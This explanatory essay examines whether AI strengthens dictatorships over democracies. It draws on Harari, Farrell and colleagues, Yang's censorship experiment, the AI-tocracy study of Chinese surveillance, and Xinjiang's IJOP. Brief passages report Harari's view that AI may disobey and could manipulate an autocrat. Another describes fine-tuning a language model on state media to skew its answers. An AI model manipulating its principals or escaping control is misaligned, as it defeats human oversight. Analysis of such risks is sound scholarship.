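# Does AI Favor Authoritarian Regimes?

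## Harari's argument that AI favors dictatorships

Political scientists and commentators on technology disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) strengthens authoritarian governments more than democratic ones. The best-known argument that it does is *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, which the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari published in The Atlantic in October 2018. Harari (2018) argued that dictatorships fell behind in the twentieth century partly because they gathered more information in one place than anyone could use, and that AI could turn this centralization into a strength. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied that machine learning worsens these regimes' information problems.

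The question draws attention partly because freedom has been shrinking while AI has been improving. Freedom House, an American nonprofit that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, counted 2025 as the 20th year of global decline in a row in *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026). *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Freedom House's separate survey of the internet found a 16th yearly decline, and that only 9.1% of the world's internet users live in countries it rates free. These figures cannot settle the question, because the global decline began in 2006, well before police forces could buy the kind of AI that Harari had in mind, so something else must have started it.

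An autocracy, also called a dictatorship or authoritarian regime, is a state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free elections. Most of what people now call AI is machine learning. Instead of writing every rule by hand, programmers build software that finds patterns in examples, called training data, and applies them to new cases. For example, a face-recognition system trained on millions of labeled photographs can identify the person in a new one. More training data usually means fewer errors, though each extra example tends to help less than the one before.

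Harari wrote while specialists were changing their minds about digital technology. In *Liberation Technology*, the political scientist Larry Diamond (2010) used the title phrase for any information and communication technology that can expand political, social and economic freedom. His opening example was from China in 2003, when online outrage over a young migrant's death in custody helped push the government to announce that it would close more than eight hundred detention centers. He also warned that China, Belarus and Iran were learning to filter the internet and identify dissenters. The Institute for Global Affairs' *The State of Technology* (2019) recalled that the Arab Spring uprisings across North Africa and the Middle East had seemed to confirm the hopeful view, which had since begun to look shaky. By late 2018 the common phrase was "digital authoritarianism". Adrian Shahbaz (2018),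 in *Freedom on the Net 2018*, used it for governments' use of technology to control their citizens, and reported that Chinese companies were supplying facial recognition and data-analysis tools to governments with poor human rights records. Shahbaz and Funk (2019), in *The Crisis of Social Media*, described a once liberating technology as a conduit for surveillance and electoral manipulation. In *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, Diamond (2019) now warned of a "postmodern totalitarianism" that advances in AI could fuel.

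### The essay of 2018

Harari offers a reason why AI might suit one kind of regime better than another. He treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data, rather than as the rival ethical systems people usually consider them to be. Democracies spread information and the power to decide among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate both in one place.

Harari argues that whether centralized or distributed decision-making works better depends on the technology available. In the twentieth century, nobody at the center could process all the information fast enough to decide well. He thinks this helps explain why Soviet leaders decided so much more badly than American ones, and why the Soviet economy fell so far behind. This explanation assumes that the right information reached Moscow but officials could not process it fast enough. The economist Friedrich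 Hayek had instead blamed knowledge that never reaches a planner at all, a problem that faster processing does not solve.

Harari argues that machine learning can overcome the lack of capacity to process information centrally. Computers can analyze far more information than a ministry's staff could, and machine learning works better with more data. He says a country that disregards privacy and puts all the information about a billion people into one database will end up with much better algorithms than a country that respects privacy and has partial information on a million. The wish to concentrate all information in one place, which was the main handicap of authoritarian regimes in the last century, may therefore become their decisive advantage in this one.

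That comparison varies both the number of people and the completeness of each record, but the number of people has little to do with the form of government. Most autocracies are not large, and the leaders Harari names in the race to accumulate data are companies, Google and Facebook as well as China's Baidu and Tencent. His argument therefore depends on a narrower premise, that an autocrat can compel complete records while a democracy has to ask for them.

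His example of genetics fits this narrower premise well. He writes that a government that made DNA sequencing compulsory and collected everyone's medical records in one place would pull far ahead of societies that keep such data private in genetics and medical research. This may be the strongest example in the essay, because fear does not distort the data, since a person's DNA is the same whether or not they are afraid. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to politics, where people have reason to hide what a ruler most wants to know.

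Another passage of the essay fits poorly with its emphasis on data. Harari recounts how AlphaZero, a Google program, learned chess in four hours by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It then played a hundred games against Stockfish 8, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72. A computer can generate its own training data for chess because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner, but a government that wants to predict its citizens' behavior must still collect data about them. A giant national database therefore helps with tasks that concern the people in it, but is not a general advantage in AI.

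Besides his argument about efficiency, Harari makes one about surveillance. His real-world example is the Israeli-occupied West Bank, which he calls a working prototype for a total-surveillance regime. Israeli microphones, cameras, drones or spy software are likely to pick up Palestinians who make a phone call, post on Facebook or travel between cities, and algorithms help the security forces find people they consider potential threats. He says Israel therefore needs surprisingly few soldiers to control roughly 2.5 million people. He does not say how many soldiers it needs, or how many it needed before, so the claim rests on his own judgment.

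He also reports a failure of the same system. In October 2017 a Palestinian laborer posted a photograph of himself next to a bulldozer with the greeting "Good morning!" Facebook's translation software turned the greeting into "Hurt them", and Israeli forces arrested the man, then released him when they realized the mistake. This false positive still increased the security forces' control, because anyone who heard about the arrest had another reason to be careful on Facebook. Harari treats the West Bank as a primitive preview of what billions of people may live through.

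In the essay's most famous example, Harari imagines that North Koreans might one day have to wear a bracelet that monitors what they do and say, along with their blood pressure and brain activity. If the sensors picked up anger when the wearer looked at a picture of Kim Jong Un, that person could be in a prison camp the next day. Dictators have long had trouble learning what people think because frightened people hide it, and such a device would get around that problem. But it might not be able to tell anger from fear. The signs Harari mentions, higher blood pressure and activity in the amygdala (a part of the brain involved in emotion), accompany both, and a citizen who knows what the bracelet is for has good reason to feel afraid on seeing Kim's portrait.

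Much of this argument depends on the premise that AI "will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel". Harari thought in 2018 that people should worry about this obedience rather than the rebellion science fiction had taught them to fear. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police officers, who might refuse an order, and machines that never refuse would make rulers less dependent on them.

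He also assumes that political power follows economic value. In his account, the people who carried out the revolutions in Russia, China and Cuba had no political power, but the economy could not run without them. He writes that automation could create a "useless class" by 2050, that people who lose their economic value might also lose their political power, and that it is much harder to struggle against irrelevance than against exploitation. This premise applies to every kind of state, so if it is right, ordinary voters in democracies lose political power even if AI doesn't give dictators better information.

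Harari presents the outcome as uncertain. He qualifies nearly every step of the argument with "may" or "might", and he ends by calling for rules on the ownership of data and for ways to keep distributed processing more efficient than centralized processing.

### What *Nexus* keeps and what it changes

By July 2023, Harari's worry had shifted toward the weakness of democracies. He warned that if people cannot tell real humans from fake ones, trust will collapse, and free society with it (Fortune, 2023). He added: "Maybe dictatorships will be able to manage somehow, but not democracies." On this view, AI can favor dictatorships without making them more efficient, because bots can ruin the public conversation that democracy depends on and dictatorship can do without.

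*Nexus*, Harari's 2024 history of information networks, keeps his earlier comparison of regimes. He repeated it in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema magazine's editor, Nathan Gardels. He described dictatorship as a centralized network and democracy as a distributed one, and said Soviet officials could not cope with the information they received. But when Gardels asked how AI affects the two models, Harari began with "We don't know yet". He now called the idea that AI favors dictatorships "one prominent hypothesis" and gave reasons to doubt it.

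Harari's doubt most relevant to the essay, as he told Gardels, is that AI is very fallible and a dictatorship has no mechanism for finding and undoing the mistakes of the center. Democracies have several, including elections, courts and free media. He said "Leninist AI", his name for the centralized version, would sooner or later make some terrible mistake that nobody could correct. The 2018 essay blamed bad Soviet decisions on officials' inability to process information in time. In his later account, the decisions were also bad because nobody could replace the people who made them, a problem that faster processing at the top would not solve.

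Harari's other doubt is that AI could endanger dictators themselves. He points out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, while generals, governors and relatives assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. Autocrats most fear a subordinate who grows more powerful than they are, and he argues that an autocrat who relies on AI is bringing in such a subordinate. In SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview with the Romanian news site, he said that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and others. In an authoritarian network, it would have to manipulate only one paranoid individual. SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide to the book, quotes his verdict that dictators are probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield", and adds that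 regimes cannot control bots through fear or punishment as they control people.

The Roman history is good evidence about emperors but little evidence about machines. Generals had ambitions, so the analogy holds fully only if AI systems come to pursue aims of their own. A weaker version doesn't require that assumption. A ruler who gets all his information through one system depends on whoever builds and maintains it, and is misled whenever it is wrong.

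Since then Harari has moved further from his 2018 view that people should fear AI because it would do as its masters wished. In July 2026 he told El País's Antonio Jiménez Barca (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari*, that AI is an agent that makes decisions, unlike a tool, which its user fully controls. That October, in a conversation published by The Nerve as *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said there is no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. If AI does not obey, a dictator cannot count on using it to consolidate power, but on Harari's view now, no other government can count on controlling it either.

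Harari still holds something like his older position, that AI favors dictatorships, for simpler AI systems. He told SpotMedia that the Securitate, the secret police of communist Romania, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers at its height but still could not keep track of everyone all the time. A future dictator could use phones, cameras and drones to watch people, and AI to analyze the information. He said this has begun in Iran, where facial recognition cameras identify women who drive without a hijab, and the authorities may confiscate their cars.

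### Three claims in one argument

The 2018 essay combines claims that can be true or false independently. One is that AI helps a ruler learn what citizens think, what officials conceal, and whether a policy is working. National DNA records would add to a government's knowledge, as would the bracelet if it worked, but the mistranslated greeting left the security forces less informed than if they had read the post themselves.

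The claim that AI helps a ruler control people concerns their behavior, specifically whether they protest less and comply more. A ruler can control people without knowing what they think. The Iranian cameras only need to detect an uncovered head, and a driver who covers hers to keep her car may detest the law as much as before. Knowing what people think also doesn't guarantee control, since a government may learn of widespread anger and have no means of calming it.

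Neither claim shows that autocracies gain more from AI than democracies do, as the word "favors" in Harari's title requires. Democracies use AI too, and Harari writes that several of them are building unprecedented systems of surveillance. His main example is hard to place in this comparison because Israel holds competitive elections in which the Palestinians of the West Bank have no vote. The comparison also depends on what counts as a gain. Harari means economic performance when he discusses the Soviet Union, but a ruler's hold on power when he imagines the bracelet. A regime can keep power without economic success. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for three generations, mostly without AI, over one of the poorest economies in Asia.

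## Whether repression spoils the data that AI learns from

The computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee has compared data to oil, and China to OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) describes the reasoning that China, with more than a billion people and few protections against state surveillance, seems bound to win any contest in which data is the key resource. Harari's argument about a billion-person database rests on the same idea.

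One reply is that technology and talent matter more than data, and that American universities give the United States an advantage in both. Farrell and his coauthors add that data is far less interchangeable than oil. Netflix's model of its users almost certainly differs from Amazon's, even when those users are the same people, and skill at choosing short videos for teenagers doesn't carry over to weapons on a battlefield. But their main objection is that an autocracy's data is likely to be wrong.

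### Hayek's argument and faster computers

Friedrich Hayek's objection to central planning applies even where everybody tells the truth. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows something about a particular place and time. In his example, if a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises and buyers everywhere use less tin. They need to know only the price, not why it rose, so no planner has to collect that information.

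Computers have weakened part of this argument. Payment apps, phones and delivery companies now record much of what only a shopkeeper used to know, and software can act on it within seconds. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade argue that algorithms work partly like a bureaucracy, because they sort people into categories, and partly like a market, because they adjust as they allocate things. A ride-hailing company that raises fares when it rains, for example, is making the kind of adjustment Hayek thought only markets could make.

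But the company learns the right fare by watching real passengers accept or refuse it. Hayek also held that markets create some of the knowledge they use, because people find out what they would pay for a product, or how to make it more cheaply, when they have to choose and compete. A planner who abolished the market would have no such choices to record, however fast the computers were. This argument is strong against a Soviet-style command economy but much weaker against today's China, which lets markets set most prices and can feed the results into its models.

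Politics has no equivalent of a market price, which reflects what many people know and want. Elections come closest, but an autocracy either doesn't hold them or fixes the result. So its rulers must rely on what officials report and what citizens are willing to say, and both have reasons to mislead them.

### How false reports could reinforce themselves

Farrell first set out the problem in November 2019, in *Seeing Like a Finite State Machine*. He argued that bias in the data would lead to errors, the errors would produce more biased data, and few people would be in a position to point this out. He called his view "no more than a plausible conjecture". It contradicted the belief, held by many people in Washington at the time, that machine learning was turning China into an all-efficient state. His title alludes to *Seeing Like a State*, in which the political scientist James Scott described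 how twentieth-century governments simplified their societies in order to measure them, then made disastrous plans from the measurements. Farrell argued that machine learning could repeat these disasters in a form that is harder to notice.

The 2022 essay's conjecture starts with officials whose careers depend on a number. For decades Beijing promoted local officials partly for economic growth, so they often manipulated the growth figures, or pursued growth while leaving debt and pollution to their successors. If the government then trains a model on those figures to decide which policies work, the model will rate the policies of the most dishonest provinces highest. The government spreads those policies, officials everywhere report that they are succeeding, and those reports become the next round of training data. In a democracy, a newspaper or an opposition party would probably expose the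 failure at some point, but an autocracy has silenced them.

Wallace had already found evidence for the first step. In *Juking the Stats?* (2016), he compared the growth that Chinese provinces reported with the growth in their electricity use, which normally moves with output but attracts less attention. The gap widened in years when a province's leadership changed, when good figures would have helped an official most. Electricity use is an imperfect check because an economy that shifts from steel to services needs less electricity, but there is no obvious reason for that shift to coincide with changes in leadership.

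The essay's other Chinese examples also concern officials and targets. Xi Jinping presented his campaign against rural poverty as a victory for big data and AI, and later acknowledged that some officials had moved villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local authorities bypassed the system and punished Li Wenliang, the doctor who raised the alarm.

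These cases show that autocracies have severe information problems, but not that machine learning made those problems worse. Officials falsified poverty figures and hid an epidemic for reasons that would have applied in 1960. Farrell (2023) conceded in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that the essay's boldly stated arguments were better described as "plausibility claims".

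There is also a good argument that machines could reduce the problem. Wallace caught the provinces by using a number they had not falsified, and a central government can do the same with satellite images, card payments or traffic sensors. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told her colleague Rory Truex that a government that gets information from a machine depends less on human agents whose interests differ from its own. But officials adapt, and once Beijing begins promoting them for electricity use, they will have a reason to use more than they need.

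Farrell and his coauthors think machine learning harms democracies too. It can spread disinformation and make confident mistakes based on prejudice hidden in data, which damages the public debate that democracies learn from. But they think others exaggerate this damage. They cite research suggesting that YouTube's recommendations mostly affect people who were already looking for extreme videos, and they see no good evidence that algorithms can change deeply held political views.

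Their main point about democracies is that people can see the bias and fight it. The writer Cory Doctorow gives a good example in Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*. The researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac gave Oakland's 2010 drug arrests to PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur. It directed police to a mostly Black, working-class neighborhood, although a national health survey indicated that people used drugs all over the city. When they simulated the arrests that would follow and added them to the data, the program wrongly predicted crime there with even more confidence. This is the loop that Farrell fears, and it arose in a democracy. Lum and Isaac could expose it because an independent survey existed and nobody stopped them from publishing the comparison.

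Seeing a problem doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed, and Farrell noted that people find it harder to organize against an algorithm than against open discrimination. An autocracy can also survive very bad information. During the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials wildly exaggerated grain harvests and tens of millions of people starved, but the Communist Party stayed in power. The loop is therefore a better reason to expect bad policy than to expect a regime to fall.

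### Yang's censorship experiment

Eddie Yang, a political scientist now at Purdue University, tested a narrower version of the argument, that repression makes AI worse at censorship. People who fear punishment may misstate their views in public, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, or they may say nothing. Of 523 Chinese social media users surveyed for *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), 90.4% admitted to censoring themselves at least a little. A model trained on posts by people who fear punishment will have few examples of the opinions that the government most wants to find. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the newest version of his paper.

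Yang began with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service like Twitter. By Doctorow's account of the 2023 draft, they came from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, before the authorities required platforms to treat certain posts about it as sensitive. Yang took them as a sample of what people say when they are not censoring themselves. He scored the posts with a model that a Chinese social media company uses to rate political sensitivity, to identify the ones a censor would want to catch. He then simulated different levels of repression, in which people who would have posted sensitive material kept quiet or wrote something safer, and measured how well AI trained on the resulting data could do the censor's job.

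Accuracy fell as repression rose, and fell further in a simulated crisis, when people stopped hiding their views and used language the system had hardly seen before. A government most needs its censors to work during such a crisis. Adding more posts of the same kind barely helped, because a subject nobody dares to mention would still be missing from ten times as many posts. Adding posts by Chinese-language Twitter users, which the Chinese government could not delete, did help.

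Accounts differ on how far the Twitter posts solved the problem. Farrell reports that they improved accuracy significantly. Doctorow agrees, but adds that the model remained "wildly inaccurate" next to one trained on uncensored posts. Law (2026), a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, concludes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that outside data does not make up for the bias. These accounts are compatible, because outside data helps but does not fully fix the problem. Farrell compares the improved model with one trained only on Weibo, while Doctorow compares it with an ideal that no dictator can have.

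Law explains why it is likely to remain partial. People on Weibo and WeChat evade censorship with puns, homophones and allusions, which differ from the way Chinese speakers write on foreign platforms. He advises Chinese users of those platforms to write plainly, so that they don't give the censors examples of coded speech. Chinese companies still employ human censors to judge the ambiguous cases that the software flags. Some protests also contain no words for a text filter to detect, as in 2022, when people demonstrating against COVID-19 restrictions held up blank sheets of paper.

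The experiment has some weaknesses. The "uncensored" posts about the pandemic in early 2020 were probably somewhat guarded too, because the people who wrote them had lived with censorship for years and authorities in Wuhan had just punished a doctor for talking about it. Yang's standard of accuracy was also a real company's model, which presumably learned from Chinese data with gaps, though the company evidently found it good enough to use.

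One reason the data might be good enough is that a platform can keep a copy of each post it deletes, and that copy is a labeled example of what to delete next time. A post that someone was too frightened to write leaves no such example. A government that relies on quiet deletion may therefore train better censorship models than one that relies on terror.

China seems to have followed a similar strategy. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes how the central government keeps learning from the internet while preventing people from using it to organize. Farrell points out that Chinese officials also run private opinion polls and accept petitions. But he and his coauthors argue that this tolerance will be harder to maintain now that Beijing puts more emphasis on social harmony and on protecting senior officials from criticism. If they are right, the data will get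 worse because of a political choice that a later leader could reverse.

Yang's results can also support a conclusion very different from Farrell's. Farrell reads them as evidence of a hidden weakness, since autocracies depend on free societies for accurate information. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts 2023) emphasizes that data flows in both directions. Autocracies collect useful material from open societies, while AI developers in democracies take in text shaped by censorship and propaganda. The Journal of Democracy's author page *Eddie Yang* summarizes the essay as saying that autocracies "have the advantage" in this contest. The dependence Farrell describes is real, but it does an autocracy little harm as long as anyone can read posts from free societies for free.

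### What large language models change

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text before they are adapted to a particular task. A censor who uses one doesn't have to start with local examples of dissent, because the model has already been trained on a great deal of political argument from elsewhere. This should reduce Yang's problem but won't remove it, because the training text will still lack new slang and private allusions. In 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset for training such a model to censor. Xiao Qiang, a Berkeley researcher who examined the dataset, said that a model trained this way would make state control of information much more efficient and fine-grained than keyword filters and manual review do. This is a forecast, and nobody outside the project has measured how well the system works.

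Censorship also affects what these models learn. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) studied word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word by numbers so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. They trained one set on Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, and another on Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that follows the censors' rules. "Democracy" was closer to "stability" in the Wikipedia version and closer to "chaos" in the Baidu one. Baidu Baike is also much larger, with more than 27 million entries compared with Chinese Wikipedia's 1.3 million, according to *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang 2024).

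Western companies train on this material too. Fortune (2026) describes a study in Nature, by Hannah Waight and colleagues, that found more than three million Chinese-language documents with state-coordinated content in CulturaX, an open dataset that developers use to train language models. Several versions of Claude and GPT could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%, a sign that their training data included this material. After the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on state media, it gave more favorable answers about China's leaders and institutions. Repression therefore spoils data for democracies as well, at least in Chinese, which reduces any advantage they might have gained from their own more accurate data.

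The Chinese government also requires developers to censor their chatbots. For a study in PNAS Nexus, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics, and the Chinese models refused to answer far more often. Pan told Truex that there was a very clear change after the rules came out. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* compared four Chinese chatbots in 2024 and found that tighter control of content made them worse at open-ended questions.

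Repression seems to have done little damage to the general abilities of Chinese models. Pan and Roberts both say the models perform very well on most tasks, which have nothing to do with politics. The failures they describe are minor. Pan was using DeepSeek to plan her relatives' visit to the Great Wall when the conversation reached Mao Zedong, and the app deleted the whole chat, including the ticket prices. Roberts found that DeepSeek refused to analyze some Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. Pan cautions that nobody knows how often politics disrupts ordinary work in this way.

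The Great Wall episode also suggests that some of the censorship is done by a filter outside the model, because DeepSeek had evidently produced an answer before the app removed it. A ministry that wanted a franker account of public opinion could run the same model without the filter. It would still miss what citizens had been too afraid to write, but the rules for public chatbots needn't restrict what the officials who impose them can see.

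Roberts thinks that AI currently makes censorship easier for a different reason. Social media let millions of people publish, while chatbots concentrate users on a few models that a few companies control, much as television once concentrated viewers on a few channels. China can block ChatGPT and regulate the domestic alternatives, and most people will use what is available. Pan thinks Chinese companies can offset this by publishing many of their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, as they already do. Anyone with the skill and hardware can download such a model and retrain it to discuss forbidden subjects. That helps determined users more than it helps the majority, who will keep using the official app.

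### Words, faces and records

Almost all the evidence so far concerns what people say or write. Fear should do less damage to data about faces and movements, much as it leaves Harari's DNA records intact, because people can easily change what they say but not how they look or which route they take to work. A face-recognition system learns to match photographs, and photographs of frightened people are as useful for this as photographs of contented people.

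People do hide from cameras. Truex mentions masks and makeup, and Pan noticed on a visit to China in 2025 that most women outdoors wore sun masks that exposed only their eyes and mouths, probably to protect their skin. But hiding a face leaves data missing, whereas insincere praise makes it misleading. A camera's operator knows that it has failed to identify someone in a mask, while a censor who reads a loyal post can't tell whether the author means it. Leaving a phone at home also creates a gap in the record of a person's movements without making the rest of it false.

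Medical records are less reliable than this distinction suggests. Politics doesn't affect a blood test, but in Wuhan it did affect the people who had to report the results, and Beijing went without accurate information about an epidemic that local doctors had already noticed. A patient may also avoid a clinic if a diagnosis would mean quarantine. The reliability of data depends on whether someone with a reason to lie or hide can keep the facts out of it. Cameras and phones often record facts without relying on such a person, but hospital and poverty statistics usually rely on one.

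A government must still interpret even accurate data about faces and movements. A camera can show that a particular woman stood in a square on Tuesday, but not whether she is a threat. To predict that, a system needs examples of people who were threats, and these come from arrest records and informers' reports. Farrell and his coauthors argue that a model trained on such records will learn whom the police already suspected. Police who follow its predictions will then return to the same people, and the resulting arrests will seem to confirm the predictions.

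## Whether AI surveillance suppresses dissent: evidence from China

Police who arrest the wrong people may still deter protest if others see the arrests and stay home. Whether AI helps police do this is hard to measure, because they buy surveillance systems for places where they expect unrest. Chinese cities with more AI might therefore have more protests, even if the AI was preventing many others.

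In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and two other economists have made the most thorough attempt to get around this problem. They started with 9,267 episodes of political unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. They then searched about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in the northeastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

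Local police responded to unrest by buying AI. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new hires had desk jobs. This fits Harari's expectation that machines will make rulers less dependent on police officers, at least those who patrol and watch people.

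### Using the weather to isolate the effect

Weather affects whether people protest, but police purchases of AI don't affect the weather, so researchers can use it to test whether the AI reduces unrest. If people in two cities are angry on the same day, a thunderstorm may keep them indoors in one while they march under clear skies in the other, and this difference has nothing to do with either city's police or economy. Beraja and his coauthors had a program search 18 weather measurements for the combinations that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They then tested whether weather that favored protest led to less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more AI.

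AI surveillance in China made surges of protest smaller but did not end them. A one-standard-deviation increase in facial-recognition AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest by a quarter, or by about half when police had also bought cameras. Cameras alone made no difference, presumably because nobody can watch all the footage, while software can search it for a particular face.

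The main weakness of this method is that the weather is random but the earlier purchases are not. A police force that invests in facial recognition may also recruit more informants or detain organizers sooner, and these measures could be keeping people at home. Beraja and colleagues ruled out some alternative explanations. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks did not have the same effect, so the result does not arise just because well-run prefectures have less unrest and buy more technology. The result also barely changed when they took police hiring into account, but neither check covers informants or quiet detentions.

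The estimate for AI without cameras is also statistically weak. In its basic form it is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if AI had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this large up to 10% of the time. Researchers usually want no more than 5%, and the estimate meets that standard in the versions that adjust for population size. The estimate for AI and cameras together meets it in every version.

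Another problem is that the economists counted unrest from news reports. By their averages, only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as boycott threats. If the prefectures that bought AI also got better at keeping protests out of the news, the data would show less unrest even if only the reporting had fallen. The economists reply that Chinese censors have generally left news of local unrest alone, and that their results are similar for types of event that differ in political sensitivity. This makes censorship a less likely explanation, though comparing types of event would not reveal a prefecture that suppressed news of all unrest equally.

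The China Dissent Monitor, however, has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent while digital surveillance has deepened. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) cite it in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. They note that unpaid wages, seized land and polluted water still make people angry when software hides their complaints. The rise doesn't contradict *AI-tocracy*, because dissent might have risen faster without the cameras, as Carrozza and her coauthors accept. But it makes it hard to believe that AI is the main reason for China's stability, a claim Beraja and his coauthors explicitly reject.

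The purchase data also cover only 2013 to 2019, before the current generation of AI. Camera systems recognize faces, but language models can read messages and summarize files, which used to take many clerks. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) examines how a chatbot might help with surveillance tasks, including mapping people's social connections. The earlier purchases provide little evidence of how much such help would reduce protest.

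### How police contracts help AI firms

The other half of *AI-tocracy* examines firms whose first government contract came from a police or security agency in a prefecture with above-average recent unrest. Within two years, these firms had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. A likely reason is that a police contract gives a firm both money and access to a huge collection of faces and video, and the firm can use what it learns in products for shops or offices.

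Firms with these contracts were also about three times as likely to start exporting as firms whose first contract came from another part of the government. However, only about 1% of the firms with these contracts exported anything. The software figures count products but don't measure their quality, and the program that sorted the products by type of customer was right only about 72% of the time.

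The title refers to a cycle in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, the purchases help firms develop more of it, and the new products help the police prevent unrest. The economists have evidence for each step but estimated the steps separately. They did not test whether software that a firm developed after a police contract worked better against protesters than earlier software.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

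Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that no autocrat can reliably predict who in a whole population will become a threat. A predictive system scores each person, and someone must choose the score above which the police act. With a low threshold, the system flags many harmless people as threats (false positives), while with a high one it misses more real threats (false negatives). Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

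Their example is a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is 99% accurate. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. The police would have to investigate roughly a thousand harmless people for every real threat. This happens because the base rate, the share of people who are real threats, is only one in 100,000, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real threats.

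Better AI could reduce false alarms to a number that police can handle, although Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that it cannot solve the problem because no amount of processing power changes this arithmetic. If the false-alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.01%, the system would flag about 110 of the same million people. About 100 of them would be harmless, but a police force can question 110 people in a few days. At the same rate, screening all 1.4 billion people in China would produce about 140,000 false alarms. That would be a lot of injustice, but a very large police force could do the work.

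A government might reduce false alarms without a better model by running a second check on the people the first one flagged. If the second check also wrongly flags 1% of harmless people, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, 10,000 false alarms would fall to 100. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, because two systems trained on the same arrest records will tend to flag the same people.

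A better objection is that nobody may be able to build or even recognize such an accurate system. Ten threats in a million people are very few examples to learn from, and when the police detain someone because of a prediction, nobody can find out whether it would have come true.

Anastasopoulos and Lian give two other reasons, which don't depend on the arithmetic. People learn to avoid whatever the system is designed to detect, and the companies that sell surveillance systems and the officials who use them have reasons to mislead rulers. More computing power doesn't solve either problem. But hiding from surveillance also hurts the opposition, since an organizer who stops using a phone will reach fewer people. Surveillance may therefore give rulers less information about dissent while still making dissent harder to organize.

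Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can strengthen authoritarian rule when the state already has a suspect and only needs to find or identify that person. That is mostly what facial recognition does, so their argument is compatible with the results in *AI-tocracy*. They also think much of the technology's power comes from people's belief that they are being watched, and so lasts only until people see the system fail. They call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could be observing any inmate.

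### Xinjiang, where false alarms cost the government little

The calibration dilemma assumes that punishing innocent people hurts a ruler, for example by losing public support or wasting police time. A ruler who doesn't mind these losses can set the threshold very low and detain almost everyone the system flags. The Chinese government came close to this in Xinjiang, a northwestern region that is home to most of the country's roughly 11 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people with their own Turkic language. After riots in 2009 and a series of deadly attacks by Uyghurs from 2013, the authorities began a campaign of mass detention. By 2019, up to a million people were being held in camps for "political education", according to credible estimates.

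One of the main surveillance systems was the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which collected data about residents and sent the police lists of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse engineered the app officials used with it for the report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Officials used the app to record many personal details, including a person's height, blood type and car color. The platform tracked phones, identity cards and vehicles, and drew on data from cameras and checkpoints and on electricity use. Officials had to look out for 36 types of people, including those who seldom used their front door, had stopped using a smartphone, or had collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". The app also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

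Much of this was probably not machine learning. Human Rights Watch found that many of the platform's functions appeared to be simple "if a, then b" rules. For example, if a car's driver was not its registered owner, the police were supposed to investigate the driver. The researchers could not see the central system, which may also have used more advanced methods. But people had written the rules the researchers could see, and those rules depended less on AI than on easily collected data and a government willing to act on it.

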